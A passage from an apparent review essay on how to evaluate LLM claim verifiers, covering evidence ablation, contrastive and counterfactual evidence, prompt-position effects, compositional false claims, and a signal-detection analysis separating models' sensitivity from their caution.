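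The gains on FEVEROUS are good evidence that the packets changed many verdicts. Small gains are harder to interpret, because a model may gain little either because it doesn't use the evidence or because it can recall the answer without it. Llama 70B's one-point gain on ClimateFEVER could easily be due to recall, since the model judged 83% of the claims correctly without the evidence.

Qwen3 32B also gained one point on HoVer, but it was wrong about more than a third of the claims in both conditions, so prior knowledge can't be the whole explanation. The labels may also be part of the explanation. HoVer's "not supported" label covers both refuted claims and NEI claims, because annotators could not reliably tell them apart, and Bernardelle and colleagues converted the labels to "supported" and "refuted". This left models with no suitable answer when the evidence neither supported nor refuted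 a claim. BERT, a far smaller model, had reached 81.2% with gold evidence after training on HoVer's labels, which suggests that learning the dataset's conventions matters a great deal.

The claim-only scores also depend on the balance of labels and on which answer a model favours without evidence. The precision and recall figures for ClimateFEVER imply that about 72% of its claims have the same label, so always giving that label would be as accurate as Llama 8B was without evidence. Llama 8B was evidently doing better than that, because its macro-F1 was 0.71 and a constant answer would score about 0.42. Llama 70B tended to answer "refuted" when it had no evidence. On FEVEROUS it correctly labelled 91% of the refuted claims but only 34% of the supported ones. A different default would have changed its claim-only score, and therefore the evidence gain, even if it used evidence in the same way.

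Evidence gain is also a net figure:

evidence gain = P(wrong without evidence, right with it) − P(right without evidence, wrong with it)

Claude Opus 4.8 got four more AVeriTeC verdicts right out of 63 with gold evidence than with no evidence. The evidence could have corrected four verdicts and made none wrong, or corrected ten and made six wrong. Researchers who have both sets of verdicts can report the corrections and the new errors separately.

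However, comparing individual verdicts doesn't remove the ambiguity. In the fact-checking system of *ReflectFact* (2026), a model answers each reading question twice, once with the evidence and once without. When the answers match, the system treats the answer as possibly coming from memory and makes the model quote the relevant evidence word for word. This is a sensible precaution, but we would also expect the answers to match if the model read the evidence carefully and already had the fact in memory. Nor does the quotation show that the model used the evidence to reach its verdict, since a model can choose a verdict from memory and then find a sentence that fits it.

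### Evidence in the middle of a long prompt

A model can also fail to use evidence because of where it appears in the prompt. Bernardelle and colleagues put the same gold evidence inside irrelevant text from Wikipedia's article about llamas. They tested four prompt lengths, from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens (words or parts of words), and eleven positions from beginning to end. Accuracy was generally highest with the evidence at either end and lower in between. Accuracy also tended to fall as prompts got longer, although both Qwen3 models did worse at 4,096 tokens than at 8,192.

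On FEVEROUS, Llama 70B scored at least 83% at every length when the evidence came first. When the evidence was seven-tenths of the way through the prompt, the model scored 83% at 2,048 tokens but only 64% at 8,192. It scored 62% with the claim alone, so at 8,192 tokens the evidence added only about two points, even though the prompt contained everything needed to settle the claims.

ClimateFEVER was more sensitive. With the evidence four-fifths of the way through, Llama 70B scored between 44% and 65%, depending on length. It should have scored about 83% if it had overlooked the evidence and answered from memory, so the filler itself must have lowered the score. Qwen3 32B was the steadiest model, and Bernardelle and colleagues report that on average it stayed above its claim-only score at every position. But on ClimateFEVER, its best score with the evidence four-fifths of the way through was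 77%, compared with 82% for the claim alone.

A low score with a long packet is therefore weak evidence of poor reasoning, because the same model may do well with the same sentences at the top of a short prompt. The filler in this experiment was unrelated to the claims, while real search results are usually about the right subject, so the size of the effect may differ with them.

### The same claim with different evidence

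Clues in a claim can't predict the verdict if every claim appears twice, once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it. Schuster and colleagues built a set of 956 claim-evidence pairs this way. For example, they took the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor, with its supporting sentence, and wrote a second pair in which both the claim and the evidence call him American. They then swapped the evidence between the two claims to produce two refuted pairs. As a result, every phrase in the claims and in the evidence appears equally often under both labels.

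Three models trained on FEVER scored 81% to 86% on its ordinary supported and refuted claims, but only 56% to 59% on the new pairs, where random guessing would score 50%. Labelling errors can't explain a drop that large, because two people who checked a sample agreed with 94% of the labels.

Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, did the same on a much larger scale using edits to Wikipedia. One edit changed the figure for worldwide sales of the Toyota Prius from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, so the claim that Prius sales exceeded 5 million is false according to the old sentence and true according to the new one. Annotators wrote claims for about 107,000 such edits, and the resulting dataset, VitaminC, has more than 400,000 claim-evidence pairs, some of which use invented edits.

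A small model trained on FEVER labelled 95% of FEVER's test pairs correctly. Given a contrasting version of the evidence for FEVER claims, the model changed its verdict only 56% of the time. After training on both datasets, it did so 86% of the time, and its FEVER accuracy fell by less than a point. The ordinary FEVER score had therefore barely reflected how often a model followed changes in the evidence.

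*SciClaimEval* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to tables and figures in scientific papers. Each claim is a real sentence from a paper, and annotators altered the table or figure until the sentence was no longer true, such as by changing a cell or swapping two labels in a chart's legend. Besides macro-F1, the researchers report pair accuracy, the share of claims for which a model judges both the original and the altered evidence correctly. Random guessing scores 25%, and a model that always gives the same verdict on both versions scores zero.

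On the test set, o4-mini had a macro-F1 of 79.1 but a pair accuracy of 60.6%. Some gap is inevitable because pair accuracy can't be higher than ordinary accuracy. Together, the two scores imply that o4-mini gave the same verdict to both versions of the evidence for nearly 40% of the claims, and almost never got both wrong. An older model, LLaVA-v1.6 Mistral 7B, had a macro-F1 of 48.4, similar to what guessing would give. Its pair accuracy was 1.8%, far below what guessing would give, so it must have given both versions the same verdict almost every time.

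A model that gives the same verdict after a figure is altered may have relied on memory, or it may have tried to read the figure and missed the change. o4-mini's pair accuracy was lower for figures (53.3%) than for tables (65.6%), so it probably missed changes often. Low pair accuracy can therefore have several causes. Paired evidence rules out the claim's wording and the most common label as explanations for high pair accuracy, but a model can still get both versions right by taking shortcuts while reading the evidence.

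### Removing the evidence

Another check is to delete the evidence a verifier cites and ask it again. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* gives the verifier a numbered set of sentences and asks for a verdict and the sentences it relied on. The researchers remove those sentences and repeat the request, continuing for four rounds. They use only claims labelled supported or refuted, and by their standard a verifier should switch to NEI (not enough information) once the evidence is gone. In the table of FEVER results, "Accuracy kept" is the share of the original accuracy that remains, still judged against the original labels, so lower is better.

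| Verifier | Original accuracy | Accuracy kept after one removal | Accuracy kept after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 25% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with evidence removed | 95.7% | 1% | 0% |

The last two rows compare two versions of a verifier. The one trained with ordinary fine-tuning was right 96% of the time but hardly needed its evidence. The other was also trained on examples in which the gold evidence was missing and the correct answer was NEI. It was almost as accurate, and it nearly always changed its verdict to NEI when the evidence was removed.

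The researchers attribute the persistent verdicts to parametric knowledge, which is probably right for many of them, but there are other possible explanations. After one removal, the remaining sentences may still contain the fact, since FEVER's annotators did not mark all the evidence. The ordinarily fine-tuned model also saw no NEI examples during fine-tuning, so it may have learned never to give that answer, and it could easily have learned which phrases in FEVER give away the label. Removing the evidence shows that a verdict didn't depend on it, but doesn't show what the verdict did depend on.

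### Evidence that contradicts what the model remembers

Altering a passage to contradict a known fact tests memory more directly, because memory and the passage then lead to different answers. *FIDES* (2026) argues that, in question answering, poor search can't explain a drop in accuracy if the passage stays the same apart from one controlled edit. The researchers selected questions to which the model already had a strong answer, because a passage can't conflict with a memory the model doesn't have.

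In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on claims from fact-checking datasets. They asked each model about a claim several times without evidence, and counted it as confident if it gave the same verdict every time. If the verdict was right, they showed the model false evidence, which GPT-4o had made by swapping names in the real evidence or rewriting its content. If the verdict was wrong, they showed the model the real evidence. A separate test used true claims that the models had judged wrongly without evidence and that concerned events after the models' training cutoffs. The table covers only claims on which the models were confident.

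| Model | Kept a right verdict despite false evidence | Corrected a wrong verdict with real evidence | Corrected a wrong verdict about a new event |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 72% | 41% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 44% | 29% |
| Phi-4 | 49% | 43% | 24% |
| Qwen3 32B | 51% | 30% | 91% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 26% | 28% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 25% | 54% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30% | 31% | 95% |

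When given the real evidence, every model corrected fewer than half of its confident errors. Every model did better on errors it had been unsure about, and DeepSeek-v3 corrected 67% of those. This is strong evidence against simply assuming premise 4, because a model's confidence before it saw the evidence packet affected how it used the packet.

False evidence still had a large effect. Without evidence, Qwen3 32B judged 88% of the claims correctly. After it saw false evidence for the claims it had judged correctly, only 45% of its verdicts were still right. DeepSeek-v3 fell from 64% to 45%, so Qwen3 32B lost the whole advantage that its much better knowledge had given it.

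Llama 3 8B followed the false evidence 70% of the time and the real evidence 31% of the time. GPT-4o wrote the false evidence to contradict the original, so it may address the claims more directly than the real evidence does. The gap therefore doesn't establish that the model is more likely to follow evidence because it is false. The claims about new events are all true, so a model that tends to answer "supported" whenever it is given a relevant article would score very well on them. Some of the 95% may come from that tendency.

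Other work suggests that the strength of the conflict depends on the material. According to a summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), an earlier study, ClashEval, found that models gave up their own correct answer for a false retrieved one in more than 60% of cases, but less often when the false answer was implausible. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) found much less difficulty in a simpler task, turning structured facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. With Kimi K3 as the judge, texts based on false facts scored only 0.05 points lower than texts based on true ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. The effect was three to four times larger with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge, so the choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of model to test.

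### Invented names and recent events

A model's memory can't help or interfere much if the subject doesn't exist. No model can remember when the fictional Velmar Bridge closed, for example. *MemoReason* (2026) describes a benchmark that replaces real names in documents with invented ones and then produces fictional versions of the documents. The prompt for inventing names forbids ordinary first names and surnames, real places, and small alterations of famous names, and requires a check that none of the new names belongs to something real.

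Comparing a model's scores on the real and invented versions of a document is the most informative way to use the invented ones. If both versions require the same reasoning, a higher score with real names suggests that memory was helping. But even with invented names, the model can still use general knowledge, such as the number of days in March, and clues in the wording. Unfamiliar names may also make a passage harder to follow, which would lower the score for a reason unrelated to memory.

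Using claims about events after a model's training cutoff avoids the need for artificial text, but a recent claim can be about old facts. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examined fact-checks published after the cutoffs of six models and found that some of the claims concerned historical events or established policies, which the models could already know about. The date of the fact that settles a claim therefore matters more than the date of the claim. The method also won't work for later models, because their training data will include the events.

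*No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* distinguishes outcomes that a model memorised in training from evidence that appeared after the claim. Restricting the packet to material published before the claim removes only the later evidence. A model trained after the event may still have memorised the outcome.

### Whether following false evidence is an error

One could object that a good fact-checker should sometimes reject its evidence. If a web page wrongly lists Tim Roth as American, a model that ignores the page and uses the correct nationality from its training helps its user. A test that counts this as a failure appears to reward models for accepting false evidence.

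Whether a verifier should follow a misprint in the packet, like the one about the Velmar Bridge's reopening, depends on its instructions. It should follow the misprint if asked whether the packet supports the claim. If asked whether the claim is true, it should reject a misprint it knows is wrong.

Researchers can state in the prompt whether a model may use its own knowledge. One prompt in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) limits the model to the passages, "even if they contradict what you know". The prompt in the evidence-removal experiment likewise requires a verdict "strictly against the provided evidence", so keeping a correct verdict after the evidence is removed counts as a failure. Sun and colleagues allowed the models to use their own knowledge and counted keeping a correct verdict despite false evidence as a success. The two experiments score reliance on memory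 in opposite ways, and both ways are reasonable for the question being studied.

Even with a clear instruction, the score doesn't measure only reading. A model may interpret a false passage correctly but not base its verdict on it, which is an error in following the instruction. Asking for separate verdicts on whether the packet supports the claim and whether the claim is true would help to distinguish these errors from misreadings.

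The objection also depends on models being good at recognising which evidence to reject. Sun and colleagues compared nine methods, including their own, for choosing between a model's memory and the evidence it is given. They tested six models, giving each method correct evidence in one condition and false evidence in the other, and averaged the two accuracies. The best method for each model scored between 57% and 63%.

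## Which inferences the supplied evidence tests

The argument's fifth premise is that a verifier must reason to get from the packet to the label. But it may have very little to work out, even with no help from memory or from clues in the claim's wording. The table shows five kinds of work a verifier may have to do, using the Velmar Bridge as an example.

| What the verifier has to do | Claim | Evidence |
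|---|---|---|
| Match a span of text | The bridge reopened on 2 May 2023. | "The bridge reopened on 2 May 2023." |
| Recognise a paraphrase | Drivers could cross the bridge again from 2 May 2023. | "The bridge reopened on 2 May 2023." |
| Combine passages | The bridge's architect also designed the town hall. | One passage names the bridge's architect, and another lists that person's buildings. |
| Do arithmetic | The 2023 closure lasted 49 days. | The bridge closed on 14 March and reopened on 2 May. |
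| Notice that something is missing | The bridge was closed for longer in 2024 than in 2023. | It was closed for 61 days in 2024. |

A single accuracy figure combines claims that matching can settle with claims that need other kinds of inference. If matching settles nine claims in ten, a verifier that can only match could still score above 90%.

### What the datasets ask for

*What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* tries to measure this mix in LLMAggreFact, a collection of nine datasets. GPT-4o-mini explained step by step whether a document supported each of 30,400 claims, then answered yes or no. The researchers discarded the 21% of cases in which its answer differed from the dataset's label, which left about 24,100 explanations, or "reasoning traces". After reading 1,000 of them, they described six patterns:

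- finding text that directly states or contradicts the claim
- judging what the document implies without stating it
- recognising that the document lacks the information
- combining points from several places
- spotting that the claim is broader or narrower than the document
- checking a procedure step by step

Direct extraction was by far the most common. In one example, the claim appears word for word in the document. Step-by-step checking was the rarest, at under 1% in every dataset. Even the published example of it is close to matching, because the claim is a recipe instruction that the document gives in almost the same words.

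The datasets differ widely in the inferences they require. About half of the claims in AggreFact-CNN, which come from news summaries, required combining information. Recognising an absence appeared in under 1% of AggreFact-CNN traces but in over 70% of FactCheck-GPT traces. An exact overall share for direct extraction isn't available, because its published count (27,988) is larger than the total number of traces (24,100). The researchers also don't explain how they extended the categories from 1,000 traces to the full set.

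A bigger limitation is that GPT-4o-mini wrote the traces. They record how it justified its verdicts, which may differ from how it reached them and from the reasoning needed to verify the claims. A trace can also contain an error and still end in the right verdict. One published trace, from a small verifier the researchers trained, equates 100°C with 100°F before giving the correct figure of 212°F.

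Discarding the 21% of the collection that GPT-4o-mini got wrong probably made the datasets look easier than they are. The discarded claims will include some with bad labels, but also many of those that need difficult inference. Even if none of the discarded claims involved direct extraction, it would still be common in the full collection.

The small, one-billion-parameter verifier also made different errors on different material. Its most common error on LLMAggreFact was accepting a claim because it shared words with the document, followed by failing to combine information from different sentences. On SciFact's scientific claims, 41% of its errors came from excessive caution. For example, it rejected a claim about the 1,000 Genomes Project because the document didn't mention the number of genomes. On claims based on school mathematics problems, 43% of its errors were in arithmetic. Larger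 models may well make a different mix of errors, but a benchmark of mostly news summaries would apparently do little to test a verifier's arithmetic.

Jacovi, Ambar and colleagues (2024) had already tried to test harder inferences. Their *CoverBench* contains 733 claims from nine datasets that involve tables, long documents, calculation, specialist knowledge or several dependent steps. To limit the role of memory and wording, they favoured claims that models judged wrongly without the evidence. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached a macro-F1 of 68.9, where guessing would give about 50. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that the leading models of 2024 were far from solving such claims even with the evidence supplied.

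Altering the numbers in a claim is another way to find out whether a verifier is only matching text. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) does this with real-world claims and gold evidence. One claim gives the US unemployment rate in February 2020 as 3.5%, which the evidence confirms. The altered version says "six percent" and is paired with the same evidence.

A Qwen3 8B model trained on the ordinary claims accepted 96% of the true ones. When those claims were altered to be false, it rejected only 9%. It had evidently learned to accept claims for reasons largely unrelated to the numbers. Adding altered claims to the training data raised the rejection rate to 98%.

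GPT-5.4 Pro, with no special training, rejected 74% of the altered claims, but the rate varied widely with the type of alteration. It rejected 86% to 93% when the alteration was a wrong number, range or approximation. It did much worse when the researchers inverted the value (39%) or replaced its digits with "#" symbols (17%). The answer key counts a claim with a hidden number as false, but most people would probably say they can't check it.

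### The closed-world rule and its shortcut

A claim can also have several parts, and a verifier may not check them all. *When Verification Fails* tests for this using the closed-world rule, under which a verifier should accept a claim only if the evidence supports every part, and reject it otherwise. "Reject" therefore covers both refuted claims and those with not enough information (NEI).

The shortcut is to check only the most prominent part of a claim. The researchers define this as the part that the evidence addresses most directly, usually the main assertion, which a reader can check against one sentence or table cell. For example, the claim "The Velmar Bridge was closed for 61 days in 2024, less than in 2023" is false, but the evidence states the 61 days, so a verifier using the shortcut accepts it. The closed-world rule also requires checking the comparison with 2023, which is wrong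 because the bridge was closed for only 49 days that year.

Ordinary benchmarks can't tell the two procedures apart if they meet two conditions. The evidence must support every part of each true claim. In each false claim, it must contradict exactly one part, and that part must be the most prominent. The proof takes each kind of claim in turn:

1. If the claim is true, the closed-world rule finds every part supported and accepts. The shortcut finds the most prominent part supported and also accepts.
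2. If the claim is false, the closed-world rule finds a contradicted part and rejects. That part is the most prominent one, so the shortcut also rejects.

The procedures give the same verdict on every claim, so no score computed from those verdicts can show which procedure a verifier used. Real benchmarks meet the conditions only roughly, but their makers often create false claims by changing one conspicuous number, name or trend.

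A benchmark can tell the two procedures apart only if it includes false claims whose most prominent part is true, because the shortcut accepts these claims and the closed-world rule rejects them. The researchers built such claims from three datasets, using clinical trial reports from NLI4CT, tables of scientific papers from SciTab, and charts from SciVer.

GPT-5-mini was given a true claim and wrote a three-layer graph of its evidence. The bottom layer contains five facts stated directly in the source. The middle layer has three statements, each combining at least two of those facts, and the top layer has three conclusions, each combining at least two of the middle statements. The model then inserted one error in the middle or top layer and rewrote the claim to match, leaving the bottom layer unchanged.

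One SciVer chart compares two image-recognition models at nine levels of noise. The true claim is that one model scores about 0.15 higher than the other at level 3. The false version is that the same model keeps a similar advantage across most of the noise levels. The figures for level 3 are still right, so a verifier has to check the other levels to find the error.

The table shows how eight models did on SciVer.

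| Model | True claims accepted | Ordinary false claims rejected | New false claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.9% | 92.5% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.4% | 84.5% | 73.4% |
| o4-mini | 78.9% | 87.8% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 59.2% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 75.6% | 87.3% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.3% | 90.6% | 76.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.6% | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.6% | 91.1% | 85.9% |

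Every model did worse on the new false claims. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the largest drop, from 87.3% to 60.6%. The drops were smaller on the other datasets, at 5 to 14 points on NLI4CT and 2 to 15 on SciTab. Larger models also had this problem. Qwen3 32B rejected 94% of the ordinary false claims on NLI4CT but only 73% of the new ones. The new claims tend to be longer, so the researchers also rewrote some ordinary false claims in a longer, more formal style. Models rejected the rewritten claims about as often as the originals, so length probably isn't the cause.

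The results don't establish the researchers' conclusion that models use the shortcut by default. A verifier that used only the shortcut would accept every new claim, but these models rejected 51% to 88% of them on SciVer, so they must check more than the most prominent part at least some of the time. A verifier that tried to check every part but often made mistakes when combining facts would also show the same drop.

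The new claims also have some faults. One author validated them alone, keeping 583 of 685. In the published NLI4CT example, the false claim says that women may enrol in a trial "regardless of their geographic or ethnic background", but the trial is open only to Japanese women. One sentence of the trial report refutes the claim, although the instructions to GPT-5-mini required claims that no single sentence could refute. The SciTab results also deserve less weight, because Jacovi and colleagues left that dataset out of their benchmark after a manual check had revealed many wrong labels.

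### Locating facts or combining them

A verifier that accepts one of the new claims may have overlooked the relevant facts, or it may have found them and failed to put them together. The researchers tried to separate these explanations by giving eight models progressively more of the graph:

- the source alone
- the source and the individual facts
- the source, the facts and the middle-layer statements that combine them
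- the source and the whole graph, including the conclusions

Giving the models a list of the facts did not consistently help. Their performance did not change on NLI4CT, improved slightly on SciTab and declined on SciVer. The list should have helped if the models had been overlooking those facts. Adding the middle-layer statements helped on all three datasets. With the whole graph, the models rejected nearly all of the false claims on NLI4CT and SciTab. On SciVer they only returned to their original level, perhaps because written descriptions interfered with reading the chart.

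This is fairly good evidence that locating facts was not the main difficulty, at least for text and tables. The evidence that combining them was the difficulty is weaker, because the added statements can reveal the answer. In the chart example, one middle-layer statement is that the figures for level 3 don't establish the same relation across all noise levels, which is the error in the false claim. A model that improves after reading it may have needed only to compare that statement with the claim.

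### Inference or caution

The SciVer table also shows that models differ in how readily they accept claims, true or false. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected more false claims than GPT-5-mini, but it also rejected almost half of the true ones. It may be worse at telling true claims from false ones, or just have a stricter threshold for accepting claims.

Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. It treats the support that a verifier finds for a claim as a number, and the verifier accepts the claim when that number exceeds a threshold. The simplest version assumes that the numbers for true claims and for false claims follow two bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres, and a positive value means that the verifier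 is cautious about accepting claims.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas in a study of how models decide whether to act. For claim verification, let H be the share of true claims accepted and F the share of false claims accepted:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

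The published SciVer results do not include the acceptance rates below, which are calculated here from the reported percentages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 52.6% of true claims and 5.2% of ordinary false ones (100 − 94.8). GPT-5-mini accepted 78.4% and 15.5%, respectively.

Claude Sonnet 4.5: d′ = 0.065 − (−1.626) = 1.69, and c = −½ (0.065 − 1.626) = 0.78

GPT-5-mini: d′ = 0.786 − (−1.015) = 1.80, and c = −½ (0.786 − 1.015) = 0.11

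The sensitivities differ by 0.11, which could easily be chance, since the standard error of that difference is roughly 0.23 with about 200 claims of each kind. The decision thresholds (the criterion) differ by 0.67, about six times the standard error.

On equal numbers of true and false claims, GPT-5-mini would be 81.5% accurate and Claude Sonnet 4.5 73.7%, a gap of nearly eight points. If both models used a neutral threshold (c = 0), the formulas predict accuracies of 81.6% and 80.1%, so about four-fifths of the gap comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5's greater caution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be the more accurate of the two on a benchmark where more than about 71% of the claims are false.

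Both models received the same chart, so search can't explain the gap between them, but the score still depended on how cautious each model was as well as how well it drew inferences. Caution and inference may also be mixed in the results of Pavlíček and colleagues' experiments, where verifiers answered "not enough information" (NEI) despite having complete evidence.

The next table applies the formulas to all eight models. The second column of sensitivities replaces the ordinary false claims with the new ones.

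| Model | d′, ordinary false claims | d′, new false claims | c, ordinary claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.59 | 1.31 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5-mini | 1.80 | 1.41 | 0.11 |
| o4-mini | 1.97 | 1.15 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.66 | 0.45 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 1.83 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.71 | 1.10 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.69 | 1.02 | 0.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.41 | 1.14 | 0.64 |

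Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 83% of the new false claims and Gemini 3.0 Flash 61%, but their sensitivities are nearly equal, at 1.02 and 0.96. The gap in rejections therefore seems to come mostly from Claude's greater caution about accepting claims, not from better reasoning. GPT-5-mini's sensitivity to the new claims is about 0.4 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's, roughly twice the standard error, so it may be better at this kind of inference.

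The lower sensitivities in the middle column probably exaggerate how much harder the new claims are. The calculation compares new false claims with ordinary true ones, and the researchers report that models accepted true claims with the same compositional structure more often than ordinary true ones. Some of the apparent loss of sensitivity may therefore come from models accepting claims with this structure more often, whether true or false.

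A further experiment tested the threshold explanation directly by giving Gemini 3.0 Flash five prompts. The most lenient told it to accept anything the evidence didn't contradict, and the strictest told it to list the claim's parts and reject the claim if any part lacked support. Stricter prompts made it reject more of the new false claims, but also more of the true ones. Plotting the share of true claims accepted against the share of false ones accepted gave a smooth curve, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lay on the same curve without any special prompt. No prompt made Gemini reject the new false claims as often as it rejected ordinary false ones. Training a Qwen3 8B model on the new kind of claim also mainly made it reject more claims.

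This test doesn't depend on the equal-width assumption, which may well be wrong. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three small models on factual questions and found that the spread for wrong answers was narrower than the spread for right ones. The estimated ratio, s, ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. An adjusted sensitivity takes this into account:

dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (s·z(H) − z(F))

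With s = 0.84, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini are nearly tied on the ordinary claims, at 1.82 and 1.81. With s = 0.52, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads by 2.08 to 1.79. Nobody has measured s for these models on SciVer, so their order is uncertain, but neither adjustment suggests that GPT-5-mini's higher accuracy comes from better inference.

A criterion also describes a model only on a particular set of claims. Dong and colleagues warn that a criterion estimated from yes-or-no labels depends on the benchmark's mix of examples, so it isn't comparable across benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a criterion of 0.78 on SciVer but only 0.34 on NLI4CT. The researchers attribute the Claude models' caution to their safety training, but they did not test this. Safety training alone would not explain why the same model's criterion is so much higher for charts than for clinical trials.

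### Noticing that a passage is missing

False claims test only part of a verifier's ability to combine evidence. A verifier should also decline to accept a true claim when the packet lacks a passage needed to support it. *INTEGROUND* (Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,625 claims from four datasets. Each claim required several pieces of evidence. Verifiers had to decide whether the evidence entailed the claim when they received the complete evidence, the complete evidence with distractors, only part of the evidence, or a mixture that did not settle the claim.

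The table gives results for EntailmentBank, whose claims follow from short statements of scientific fact. NLI-xlarge is a version of DeBERTa.

| Verifier | Accepted with complete evidence | Accepted with distractors added | Wrongly accepted with part of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI-xlarge | 87.1% | 87.1% | 20.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 84.1% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4o | 97.4% | 97.1% | 65.6% |
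| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.7% | 99.4% | 83.2% |

Distractors made almost no difference, but models often accepted claims when needed evidence was missing. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet accepted the claim that the northern hemisphere has the most sunlight in summer when the only evidence supplied was that the northern hemisphere is a hemisphere of the Earth. Cheng and colleagues conclude that language models fill such gaps with knowledge from training, which is plausible because the claims are all true and mostly familiar.

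Some of the gaps are trivial, however. The complete evidence for the sunlight claim includes the statement that a hemisphere is a kind of place, and few readers would object if it were left out. A verifier that accepts the claim without that statement is applying the same looser standard of entailment as many annotators.

These scores also depend on how cautious a model is. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 68% of the incomplete packets and Claude 3 Sonnet only 17%, but the newer model was no better at telling complete packets from incomplete ones. By the formulas above, its sensitivity is 1.51 and Claude 3 Sonnet's is 1.79, though the second figure is imprecise because Claude 3 Sonnet accepted almost every complete packet. On MuSiQue, a dataset of claims made from multi-step questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 98% of the incomplete packets but accepted only 31% of the complete ones.

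A verifier can use a claim to decide what to look for. Models have much more trouble noticing an omission when nothing in the text points to it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight designs of model-based checker, which compared notes of medical consultations with transcripts. The checkers ranked a correct note above one with added or altered facts 79% to 94% of the time, but above one with a missing fact only 50% to 63% of the time, where chance is 50%. Different wording and repeated votes mostly changed how readily the checkers reported errors.

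Listing the transcript's facts first and looking for each one in the note did help, but the two methods that did this caught only 25% and 37% of the flawed notes. A similar listing step had not helped Gemini 3.0 Flash distinguish true claims from the new false ones. The tasks differ, but a likely reason for the different results is that a list helps a model look for individual facts without helping it combine them.

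A verifier can also notice a gap and draw the wrong conclusion from it. *ClosureBench* isolates this error by stating in the prompt whether missing information counts as unknown or false. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 94% of the questions correctly, but it got all three versions right for only 77% of the scenarios where the answer depends on the stated rule. Its errors were concentrated in cases where the prompt declared the record complete for the fact in question, which made "false" the right answer. It answered "false" in only 62% of those cases. Llama 4 Maverick got all three versions right for 99% of the same scenarios, so the questions are clear enough. In a benchmark that leaves the rule unstated, a wrong NEI verdict could come from the same confusion about how to treat missing information, even if the verifier has read every passage correctly.

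## What is lost when someone else finds the evidence

The argument's third premise is that the packet contains enough evidence to establish the claim's label. Someone has to make this true by finding the right passages, often already knowing the answer. This makes the verifier's task easier, because it doesn't have to select the evidence itself.

To check the claim that the Velmar Bridge was closed for longer in 2024 than in 2023, whoever prepares the packet has to work out that the claim depends on two durations, and that one of them can be calculated from a closing date and a reopening date. They also have to decide whether to trust the newspaper's dates and whether either year had a second closure. The verifier then only has to count the 49 days between the dates and compare them with 61. The size of the packet is also a hint, because a verifier given exactly two passages can guess that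 the answer comes from combining them.

AVeriTeC's annotators started from a journalist's published fact-check. Schlichtkrull and colleagues asked them to "deconstruct" its reasoning into questions and answers, preferably using the documents it linked to. Even with this help, between 24% and 28% of claims went back for new evidence after a second reader, using the recorded answers, reached a different verdict. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call finding the right angle to criticise a claim "a substantial task by itself", which is partly why they score a system's questions separately.

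### Deciding what to look for

Some false claims have no direct refutation to find. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) discusses a claim that producing COVID-19 vaccines might kill 500,000 sharks. Before anyone checked the claim, no one had a reason to report that vaccine production would spare sharks. Fact-checkers refuted it by tracing it to the false assumption that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks. Information about squalene counts against the claim only if the claim was based on that assumption. The paper calls the assurance that it was a "source guarantee".

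"Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation" examines how PolitiFact and Snopes refuted 100 false or mostly false claims, setting aside 25 that needed other skills, such as spotting a manipulated image. The fact-checkers refuted only 20 of the remaining 75 (27%) with evidence that contradicted the claim regardless of where the claim came from. For 49 (65%), they needed a source guarantee, which is assurance that the claim was based on a particular source. They used it either to rebut the reasoning behind the claim or to show that the claim came from a source such as a satirical article. They rejected another five because no trusted evidence supported them, and one on the word of experts.

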